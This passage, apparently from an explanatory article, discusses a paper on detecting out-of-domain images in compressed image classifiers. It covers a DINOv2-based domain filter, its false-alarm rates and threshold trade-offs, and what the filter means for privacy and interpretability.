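The trained network's confidence was a poor guide even for images obviously from another domain. (The abstract gives the 53% figure for handwritten digits, but 53% is the average over eight datasets, and the figure for digits alone is 38.2%.) The results in the second row come from the same trained network and are far better, so the activations still contained much of the information about the domain, but it was not reflected in the confidence score. The paper acknowledges that its tests do not measure this information directly and that detection can fail even when the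 information is present. The results show a weakness in common detectors and are consistent with a partial loss of domain features, but they do not show a complete collapse.

### Keeping the surplus somewhere else

The paper's remedy is a *domain filter* that uses DINOv2, a frozen network pretrained on a wide variety of images. The filter measures the distance between a new image's DINOv2 activations and those of its nearest neighbours among the training images. It flags the image as outside the training domain if this distance exceeds a threshold, set so that 99% of training images pass. Images that pass go on to a detector based on the trained classifier, which is better at spotting unseen classes from the same domain.

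On average over ten of the datasets, the filter reduced the distance-based detector's false alarm rate for foreign images from 25.8% to 2.5%, with almost no change for unseen classes. It worked poorly on a dataset of rock photographs, where unusual training images, including one of a marble countertop, pushed the threshold too high. The error there fell from 52.5% to 27.9% when the researchers let only 98% of training images pass. However, a stricter threshold also flags more ordinary images, since the filter rejects roughly 1% or 2% of them by design.

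With the filter added, the system as a whole is also no longer minimal. DINOv2's activations contain a lot of information about each image that is unrelated to tissue type, possibly including details that the classifier was compressed to remove. The filter therefore defeats the purpose of compression if the goal was privacy, but does less harm if the goal was interpretability, because the extra information affects only whether the system accepts an image, not which tissue type it predicts.

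Another option is to change Y. If a classifier must also distinguish slides from other images, its minimal statistic includes the domain, but only as far as the training examples cover it. For concept models, Almudévar and colleagues suggest adding a unit to capture any information needed to predict the label beyond the listed concepts, so that the named units can stay minimal without lowering accuracy. They have not yet tested this.
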